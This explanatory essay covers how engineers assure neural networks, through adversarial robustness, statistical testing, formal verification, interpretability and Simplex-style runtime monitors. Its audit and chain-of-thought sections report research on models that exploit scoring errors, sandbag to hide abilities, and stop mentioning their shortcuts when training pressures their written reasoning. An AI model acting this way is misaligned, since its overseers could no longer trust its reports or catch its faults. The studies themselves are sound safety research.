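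*x*′ = *x* + *ε*·sign(∂*L*/∂*x*), where *L* is now the loss.

One network misclassified 89.4% of images of handwritten digits altered with *ε* = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the altered digits easily.

Researchers dispute whether the explanation holds for whole networks. It assumes that a network behaves almost linearly around a given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by calculating exactly where a network switches from one linear formula to another along a line between two images. The network used different formulas for an image and its altered version, and it switched formulas more often in the attacker's direction than in a random one. The arithmetic is still correct for a single unit, but it can't fully explain why large networks fail.

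### How robust networks have become

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered images during training and teach the network to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise as large as the alterations hardly helped, as expected from the arithmetic.

More than a decade later, the problem is smaller but far from solved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from a public ranking of robust image classifiers. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories, labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255. The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, where the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs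 in 1,000 categories, the ten most robust models average about 78% on unaltered images, compared with 91% for the best ordinary model, although part of that gap comes from differences in design.

The best model tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) classifies 79.7% of ImageNet images correctly without an attack, and 62.3% when an attack may change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The 62.3% is an upper limit, because a better attack might find failures that the standard ones missed. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models combining language with vision are also vulnerable to small changes in images, though large-scale adversarial training helps considerably.

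Resisting tiny changes also does not make a network classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, each of which two of four robust models confidently labelled differently, for example as a lion and a race car. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because one model in each disagreeing pair always matched the person's choice, but the experiment does show that none of the four was much better than the others. Testing 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images gave a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

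Adversarial examples show that a network's correct answers on neighbouring images don't guarantee a correct answer on an image between them. A volume knob is easy to trust because we can make that kind of inference about its settings. But adversarial examples are poor evidence of how often a network will fail on the road, because attackers seldom target a car's camera and ordinary sensor noise behaves like random changes, whose effects mostly cancel.

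### The case that such systems are unmanageable

Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, argues from failures like these that systems built on large neural networks are unmanageable from an engineering standpoint, and that using them in serious contexts is therefore irresponsible. He makes this argument in an essay for BCS, the British professional body for computing.

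Formal methods, which include program proof, depend on compositionality, meaning that engineers can understand a system from the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together. Boiten, who spent 20 years researching these methods, calls the behaviour of neural networks emergent, because neither the formula for each unit nor the pattern of connections helps much to explain what the whole network does. He considers emergence and compositionality almost exact opposites, so he thinks the difficulty of applying formal methods to neural networks is foundational rather than a temporary lack of tools.

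Most of Boiten's other objections follow from this. Without meaningful parts, developers can't build or verify a system piece by piece, so nothing they do during development gives them confidence in it. They have to test the finished system as a whole, but however much they test, they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible cases and have no useful way to measure that coverage. If the system can answer the same question differently each time, one correct answer shows only that it can be correct. Its errors are hard to predict, and retraining may introduce new ones. Boiten accepts some limited uses, including small roles in larger systems that can reliably detect and handle wrong outputs, and fields such as weather forecasting where people expect probabilities anyway.

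He goes further than Parnas, who accepted that use and repair could make software somewhat trustworthy. But he doesn't endorse step 4 of the four-step argument. If deploying such a system is irresponsible, then somebody is responsible for deploying it.

A model that can answer a question correctly may not do so dependably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and given four tries they succeeded on every group. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

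Repetition alone explains some of that fall. A system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions were also harder than usual, because Kelly and colleagues started from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The result therefore doesn't estimate how often these models fail in everyday use, but it does show that a single high score can be misleading when a system must do a job many times without a mistake.

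The objection that tests cover only a drop in the ocean of possible inputs is weaker. The strength of a random sample depends on its size, not on the share of possible inputs it covers, which is why pollsters can question a thousand people about a country of millions. The zero-failure bound therefore applies to a test on images drawn at random from actual use, however many other images are possible. Boiten is right that such a test can't establish extreme reliability, but testing can't establish it for ordinary software either.

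Errors also follow more of a pattern than he suggests. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers that 24 models gave to visual puzzles. In 53% of them the model misread something plainly visible in the picture, and in 41% it failed to infer something hidden. On tasks that five or more models failed, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause. A designer can use this to avoid giving models jobs they are likely to fail, such as those that depend on judging whether one object fits inside another. But classifying errors afterwards is easier than predicting which picture will cause the next one. Shared causes also make it less useful to check models against one another, since they may fail together, as Knight and Leveson's program versions did.

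Developers can still do regression testing on a retrained network, repeating old tests after the change to catch new faults. Boiten holds that such testing is impossible for these systems, which is wrong if taken literally. But modular software often gives developers reason to think that a change left behaviour outside the tests as it was. They lose that reason when they retrain a network, so they have to measure everything again, and they learn only about what they measured.

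His forecast that more data and training will make current systems more plausible but not fundamentally more reliable may be the least secure part of the case. Kelly and colleagues compared a dozen models and found that the share of question groups answered consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Still, even 92.4% on easy questions is far from what an engineer would want of a safety device.

### Statistical grounds for confidence

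Mary Shaw (2026), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from much the same facts in *Correctness, confidence, and context* but reaches a milder conclusion. She presented the argument in a keynote talk in July 2026. Software engineers have traditionally based their confidence on rigorous reasoning, knowledge of the field and expert judgement. Generative AI is instead based on statistics, so its results are predictions that are, in a phrase Shaw borrows from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, "probably approximately correct". Engineers can make only probabilistic claims about them.

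This disrupts the usual way of organising safety work, which engineers draw as a V. They work down the left side, turning the needs of the whole system into detailed requirements for each part, then up the right side, testing each part and each combination of parts against the requirements at the same level. Shaw cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman's view that machine learning breaks the V because it is probabilistic and can't provide the firm assurances that each stage needs from the one before.

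Shaw does not conclude that engineers should avoid learned components. Developers of conventional software already settle for good enough, and Shaw wants them to do so openly by aiming for "sufficient correctness". They would decide for each use which properties matter and how much confidence each one needs. The required confidence should rise with the harm a failure would do and with the degree of automation, because people are less likely to notice a problem and step in when a system is more automated.

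To keep track of the evidence, Shaw proposes replacing the fixed specification with a growing record called a credential. Each entry gives a property, its value, the degree of confidence in that value, and where the value came from. For the pedestrian network, one entry might record, as a requirement, that it must miss no more than one person in 10,000. Another might record that it missed one in 4,000 on a test track, with low confidence because the track had no rain. A reader can then see that the evidence falls short of the requirement, and why.

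Recording credentials this way is useful because it lets engineers consider proofs, measurements and human judgement side by side, but it can't make up for missing evidence. Shaw's scheme also needs a catalogue of checking methods that lists the cost of each and the confidence it provides. Shaw presents this catalogue as an open problem for the profession. Until somebody compiles it, deciding whether a product is "good enough" depends heavily on the judgement of the people who want to release it.

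Boiten and Shaw disagree mainly about step 2 of the argument. Both think a network's structure gives engineers little to reason from. Shaw accepts statistical evidence as grounds for relying on a system where the stakes allow it, whereas Boiten accepts it for serious applications only if something else catches the errors. The operating records of ordinary software support Shaw's principle, but only where failures need not be extremely rare.

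### What learning assurance establishes

Aviation regulators have tried to set a disciplined procedure for using statistical evidence. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, made "learning assurance" a foundation of its guidance on machine learning, in which developers follow planned steps to justify their confidence in a trained component instead of tracing each line of code to a requirement.

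Developers first define the operating conditions, often called the operational design domain. For a network that reads runway signs, these might include daylight, a range of distances and a clean lens. They then require the data to be complete (every relevant condition appears) and representative (conditions appear about as often as in use). When EASA commissioned Airbus Protect and two other organisations to find practical ways of meeting such objectives, data quality was the first task. Finally, the developers train the network and test it on images that were not used in training.

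The test can support a limit on the error rate. If a network makes errors on a fraction *ê* of *n* independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, implies with 95% confidence that its true error rate is at most

*ê* + √(ln 20/(2*n*)).

With 200 errors on 10,000 images, *ê* is 2% and the second term is about 1.2%, so the limit is 3.2%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights, so it applies to a network that nobody understands.

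Testing a network on a set of images works only if the developers keep those images separate from the ones they use to build it. If they try 1,000 versions of the network on the same 10,000 test images and choose the one with the best score, some of that score is luck. To allow for this, they have to replace ln 20 with ln 20,000 in the formula for the margin of error, which widens the margin from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. The images must also be independent. Ten thousand frames from twenty flights may contain little more information than twenty photographs, because consecutive frames look almost the same.

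An average error rate can hide a failure concentrated in one group. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair and the network misses all of them, its error rate may still be only 0.5%. Data requirements are meant to prevent this by making developers collect enough images of wheelchair users and report the results for them separately, but this protects only groups that somebody thought to list.

Separate test images don't reveal a flaw that they share with the training images. Landgrebe (2022), in *Certifiable AI*, describes a network that appeared to recognise horses but was responding to notes printed on the horse pictures. When researchers put the notes on pictures of cars, the network classified the cars as horses. The network would have scored well on any test set from the same source, and Hoeffding's limit would have been correct for pictures from that source. Landgrebe thinks nobody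 can explain such networks causally, and proposes specifying and testing them in combination with formal logic instead.

Engineers still have to install the network in an aircraft after it passes its tests, so a draft industry standard, ED-324, replaces the single V with two in a row, forming a W. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) explains that the first V covers design and validation, and the second covers implementation and verification on the hardware, where the standard draws heavily on DO-178C and DO-254. In the second V, engineers must show that the installed program computes the same function as the trained network. For example, if they shorten the weights from 32 bits to 8 to save memory, nearly every weight changes slightly, and they must show that the results are still acceptable.

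The second V can provide strong evidence because, unlike the first, it has a precise specification: the trained network. Engineers can compare the installed program with that network as they would compare any two programs, and show almost conclusively that the aircraft carries the network that passed the tests. Whether the network does the right thing in a given situation is still a statistical question. The limit on its error rate applies only on average and only within the defined conditions. It does not cover attackers, who choose their images instead of drawing them at random.

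These gaps help explain why the method has so far been confined to less critical functions. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) notes that EASA's guidance and the draft standard both cover only networks that stop learning before they enter service, and only failures in the two least critical classes, major and minor. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites successful demonstrations up to level C, two levels below the most critical, for tasks such as classifying runway signs. It also cites a research review that concluded that no single method is sufficient at every level. The American report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence.

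Even a major failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every wrong answer caused such a failure, the network could make only about three errors in ten billion images. A test set of 10,000 images is far too small to show an error rate that low. A network with an error rate of 1% or 2% is therefore usable only if the equipment around it tolerates nearly all of its mistakes, including runs of mistakes on similar images.

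## Analysing a trained network by proof and internal inspection

A test set shows how often a network goes wrong. To establish what it will do with an untested input, engineers have to work from its weights. They have every weight, and the network is an exact formula, so they can try to prove properties of it, as the seL4 team did for their kernel. They can also look for mechanisms inside the network, or avoid the problem by training a model simple enough to read.

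### Bounding a network's output

Researchers call the function behind the common on-or-off unit ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It replaces negative sums with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and the output

*y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*).

Suppose an engineer has to prove that *y* never exceeds 1. The simplest method is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. Both *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it allows for both units outputting 1 at once, which is impossible since *a* would have to be both greater and less than *b*.

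Splitting the infinitely many possible inputs into two cases removes the slack in the bound. If *a* ≥ *b*, the second unit outputs 0 and *y* = *a* − *b*, which is at most 1. If *b* ≥ *a*, the first unit outputs 0 and *y* = *b* − *a*, which is also at most 1.

Proof becomes difficult because there can be too many cases to check. Ten such pairs of units, each with its own inputs, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of cases. A network with *n* on-or-off units can need up to 2ⁿ cases, one for each joint pattern, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies these either/or choices as the main obstacle to proof. The general problem is also NP-complete, so a method that always solved it quickly could be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

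Proof tools are designed to avoid checking most of the cases, using the fact that many units can't switch on or off within the range being checked. If *a* is between 0.8 and 1 and *b* is between 0 and 0.2, then *a* − *b* is at least 0.6, so the first unit is always on, the second is always off, and neither needs to be split into separate cases.

The tools also use straight lines as bounds. For any *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never above (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

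*y* ≤ (*a* − *b* + 1)/2 + (*b* − *a* + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, which proves the property without splitting into cases. Ranges alone couldn't prove it, because they don't record that both units depend on the same inputs. But the line is loose in the middle (at *z* = 0 it allows an output of 0.5 when the unit outputs 0), and the slack builds up from layer to layer. When the resulting bound is too weak, the tool splits one unit or one input range, calculates new bounds for each part, and repeats.

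### From aircraft advice to the verification competition

The first substantial networks that researchers analysed this way belonged to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original design looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes. The developers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in under 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The output is one of five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn or no turn.

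Engineers can state requirements for such a network precisely. For example, the network must not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that could check such properties on networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. The tool put off splitting a unit until it had to.

The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The property holds in 139 combinations and fails in the other 47, and for each failure the tools produced an input that violates the property. A developer can act on such a counterexample without understanding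 the network.

The competition's organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. The 2026 main track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems, and 13 tools took part. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses straight-line bounds with splitting, settled 94% of the problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up settled almost as many, although two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

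These are some of the winner's results:

| Network | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advice is acceptable over a range of aircraft positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | A safety condition holds in every permitted state | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| VGG16, a photo classifier | Label survives small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | Same object stays detected after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
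| Traffic-sign classifiers | Label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | Label survives small pixel changes | 27 | 11 | 22 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 weights each and VGG16 has 138 million, yet the winner settled every problem on both. But there were only 18 problems for VGG16, and some involved changing only a single pixel. The set of vision transformers, which use the same architecture as language models, contains two networks with fewer than 80,000 weights. Their designers had to shrink them to make proof feasible, and the networks label only about 60% of small pictures correctly.

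The last row of the table comes from a search for hard cases. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties overall, and on 14% of the 10,000 for the worst network.

These networks are also much less accurate. One of them labels 57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the tool could prove that 35% keep the correct label when each colour value changes by up to 8/255. For the most robust classifier in Bunzel's comparison, the figures were about 94% and 75%, but the 75% holds only against known attacks. Developers therefore have to choose between a strong result against known attacks and a much weaker one that covers every change within the limit.

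The tools can be wrong. One gave 94 incorrect answers in the main track and another gave 58. The organisers detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool reported 123. Ladner and colleagues caution that this set may not expose false proofs, because its designers had removed almost all the problems with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other sets, so its perfect score needs confirmation. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to write out its proofs for a separate program to check, as ACL2 does for processor designs.

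Rounding is a smaller difficulty. Many tools model the network with exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each operation, so the installed network may behave differently from the model used in the proof when two scores are almost equal.

### Why nobody can prove that a network recognises pedestrians

In most of the image problems, the tool starts with one labelled photograph and tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of it. Because the changes are small, most units don't switch, so the tool has fewer cases to check. The photograph's label also supplies the right answer, which the engineer would otherwise have to define.

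To prove that a network recognises pedestrians, the engineer would need to state that the output is "pedestrian" for every image in *P*, the set of all images that show one. A proof tool needs *P* as a formula in terms of pixel values, which the developers lacked when they chose to train a network. ACAS Xu doesn't have this problem because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so "straight ahead and approaching" can be written as a few inequalities.

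The proved neighbourhoods are also tiny. In one set of problems, a robot's camera moves indoors, typically by a hundredth of a millimetre. This seems closer to real use than arbitrary pixel changes, and the winner proved 93 of the 100 properties. But a pedestrian who takes one step changes thousands of pixels by far more than any of these proofs allow. Proofs around 10,000 photographs therefore don't establish what the network will do with a new one.

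Describing the scene instead of the pixels partly avoids this problem. In another set, one network generates pictures of the road from five numbers, the distance to the car in front and four that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. Together they form a network with five inputs, and the engineer can try to prove that the estimate always stays close to the input distance. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and disproved 12. Such a proof covers every picture the generator can make within the stated limits, far more than a few altered photographs. Engineers still have to test whether real roads look like those pictures, and an accident may begin with something the generator never produces.

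Verification is further behind for language. The competition's text problems use classifiers with about 4,000 weights for tasks such as deciding whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate, larger model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof does not cover that model. The tool takes the smallest box containing the numbers for several rephrasings of a sentence and checks whether the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. It could not confirm this for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of those failures may not matter, since a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence. A successful proof covers only rephrasings whose numbers fall inside the box.

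Proof has therefore made small control networks highly analysable, which undermines any claim that learned components in general give no grounds for predicting their behaviour. Proof still mostly can't be applied to large perception and language models. Faster computers alone won't solve this, because proving that a network detects pedestrians, for example, requires a formal definition of a pedestrian, which we lack.

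### Finding mechanisms inside a large model

Researchers who study large models usually look for mechanisms instead of proofs. Their field is called interpretability. They can't simply label each unit, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things, such as legal citations and recipes. Many of them therefore train a second network to rewrite the activity **h** of a layer as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

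**h** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises using many patterns, so almost all the strengths *f* are zero for any given text. Each pattern **d** is called a feature. Researchers name a feature by examining the texts that activate it most strongly. A group of features that together produce some behaviour is called a circuit.

A name chosen this way may be wrong, so researchers check it by intervention. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas active between the mention of Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the Texas features helped cause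 the original answer, because a mistaken account of the mechanism would probably not have predicted the new one.

However, it is evidence about only one question. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In companion work, the team replaced part of the model with the features they had found, and the resulting model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. Their method also did not explain how the model determines which earlier words to use. A person needed several hours to work out the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words.

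### Blind audits

Researchers can measure how well inspection finds problems by planting a flaw and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers. For example, the program supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and didn't find it.

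This shows that access matters, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appears. Teams could find the flaw by searching the training data, which contained documents describing the scoring errors. A developer whose model acquired a flaw by accident may have no such documents.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examines sandbagging, a harder flaw to find, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide an ability. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team could not reliably tell which. Questioning failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Measurements of internal activity looked more promising but also gave misleading results. Further training on even one correct example brought back the hidden ability, but it also improved some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had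 been sandbagging.

In 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published a larger collection, AuditBench, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. They gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and counted its successes. Internal inspection sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that generated varied questions for the model. Several tools that worked well on their own did not help when the investigator had to decide how to use them and interpret the results.

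Audits like these could make inspection count as formal evidence because they measure its error rate. Suppose auditors find nine in ten planted flaws and raise no false alarms. If a new model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw, a clean audit reduces that chance to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.9), or about 1.1%. This calculation assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody has shown.

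### Whether inspection can become verification

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the aim of interpretability to a brain scan that could reveal a wide range of problems before a model is released. He said the company wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Inspection might then find a flaw that no test had triggered.

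Inspection can also lead directly to proof. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers, worked out how the models did it, and used that account to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. A better account of the mechanism allowed a shorter proof with a tighter bound, whereas a proof that ignored the mechanism had to check every input. The length of a proof and the tightness of its bound can therefore be used to measure how well a mechanism is understood. But the parts of the model that the account treated as noise added up and weakened the bounds. The task was also far simpler than those people use language models for.

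Other researchers have lowered their aims. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that features of the kind described above did worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler method called a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, fitted to labelled examples. The team moved effort away from such features. In May its leader, Neel Nanda, argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several. In December the team said it would concentrate on specific, testable problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

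A correct account of some of a model's behaviour isn't enough to verify that the model never does something, because an engineer also has to rule out every other mechanism that might do it. A circuit that accounts for 99% of a model's answers leaves 1% unexplained, and that 1% could include behaviour with a rare trigger. On the published evidence, inspection can contribute to step 2 of the four-step argument by finding flaws and confirming particular causes, but it can't yet show that a large model has no dangerous flaw.

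### Written reasoning as a record of causes

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. If that text recorded the real causes of an answer, people could read it to inspect the model. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, reports that a frontier model often wrote down explicit plans to cheat at its task, and that a second model reading those plans was very effective at catching the cheating. The paper leaves open whether such reasoning is complete.

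A model's stated reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked for cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 model in 39%. Explanations given afterwards can also be false. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

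Training can make a model's written reasoning a worse record of what the model did. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run in which the model's written reasoning affected its score. Over the run, the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the scoring, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

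This was a small run that played no part in any released model, and even at its end nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts appeared in the model's written reasoning. Still, a developer who saw only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. An admission in written reasoning is useful evidence of cheating, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model did not cheat, especially after training has put pressure on the reasoning.

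### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) for using models that people can understand as they are. For high-stakes decisions, she thinks researchers should stop trying to explain black boxes, which are models that are too complicated for a person to follow or that their owners keep secret.

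Part of the argument is that a separate explanation of a black box can't match it perfectly, because an explanation that did would be an equivalent model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell which group their case is in.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The company keeps its formula secret. Researchers found a one-sentence rule that is about as accurate. It predicts another arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. The rule is fully analysable because anyone can check what it does in every case. It is wrong about a third of the time, as COMPAS is, and readers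 may find it unfair, but they can identify which conditions they object to.

Readable models also expose problems in data. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described one that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and treated asthma as lowering the risk. In the hospital records, patients with asthma had died less often because doctors had given them intensive care straight away. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The doctors could see the mistake in the model and correct it, whereas a network might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

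Models of Caruana's type give each input its own curve and add up the results: *score* = *g*₁(age) + *g*₂(blood pressure) + …, sometimes with terms for pairs of inputs. Without pair terms, an engineer can find the highest possible score by adding the highest points of the curves. The simple range method is exact in this case because no two terms share an input, and shared inputs caused the slack in the ReLU example.

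*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. Newer evidence mostly supports this for data in tables, such as medical and credit records. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven versions of these additive models with seven conventional methods on 20 datasets, in 68,500 training runs. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. A new kind of network, TabPFN, has since beaten the best older methods on many small tables, so an accuracy gap between readable models and black boxes may be opening again.

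Images are harder. In 2019 Rudin and colleagues built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, so it can highlight a wing and display a similar one. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. But in later experiments, people's judgements of which parts looked alike often differed from those networks' matches. A person can read the comparison without being able to predict it, so these networks are much less analysable than a short rule.

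In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights were zero, with as few as one in a thousand nonzero. The models' circuits for simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, and people could follow them connection by connection. But the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the team had not managed to keep larger versions readable.

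## Placing an unverified component behind a verified one

Developers who can't prove a network safe or replace it with a readable model can still restrict its control over the machine. They leave the network as it is and verify a simpler component that takes over before the network can do harm. They may then have good grounds for saying what the whole machine will never do, even though they can't predict the network's outputs.

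The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Engineers originally used it to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The unverified component was ordinary software then, but the design works the same way for a neural network.

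### How the Simplex architecture works

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but proved correct, and the other is fast but unverified. The fast program can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or change any. A verified check then confirms that the list is in order. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts it instead. The final result is therefore correct however badly the fast program sorts.

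This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting it. For a million items, the check takes 999,999 comparisons, while a slow method such as bubble sort can take about 500 billion.

Steering a vehicle is harder to check because often nobody can say whether a particular command is the right one. Sha's answer is to check something else: whether the vehicle could still recover after carrying out the command. A Simplex system has a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, a safe controller simple enough to verify, and a runtime monitor that decides which of them is in charge. It repeats these steps many times a second:

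1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out where that command could leave the vehicle by the next check.
3. If the safe controller could still recover from there, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the safe controller takes over.
4. Once the vehicle is safe and stable again, the monitor may hand control back, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

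*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. A delivery drone's safe controller, for example, might only be able to land it.

The states from which the safe controller can always recover make up the safe region. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, define it by imagining that the safe controller takes over now and runs for *T* seconds. Let *h*(*x*) be a number that stays at or above zero while the state *x* is within the permitted limits, and let *φ*(*θ*, *x*) be the state that the safe controller would reach after *θ* seconds. Then *x* is in the safe region if

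*h*(*φ*(*θ*, *x*)) ≥ 0 for every *θ* from 0 to *T*,

and if *φ*(*T*, *x*) lies in a smaller region where the safe controller can keep the system indefinitely.

The proof that the system stays safe uses an invariant, like the proof about the Pentium's division circuit. The system starts in the safe region, the monitor accepts only commands that keep it there, and the safe controller also keeps it there, so the system never leaves. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, so developers can make the network as large as they like and retrain it every day without redoing the proof.

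The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement without a neural network. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new when the aircraft was designed, while its secondary controller uses simpler rules from the Boeing 747, which Sha says had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions the secondary controller can handle. Confidence in the secondary controller comes largely from its operating record.

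Sha's approach differs from having several versions of a program vote. According to Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, the main point is to have a simple and reliable core rather than to maximize diversity.

### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a neural network is driving a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The safe controller does nothing but brake, slowing the car by 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds. The car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m while braking, so it needs 50 m to stop. For any speed *v* and gap *d*, the safe region is

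*d* ≥ 0.5*v* + *v*²/10.

The monitor also needs a margin, because the network stays in control until the next check. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the network can accelerate by up to 3 m/s², the car could travel another 2.0 m and reach 20.3 m/s before the next check. It would then need 51.4 m to stop, so the monitor has to take over once the gap falls to about 53.4 m.

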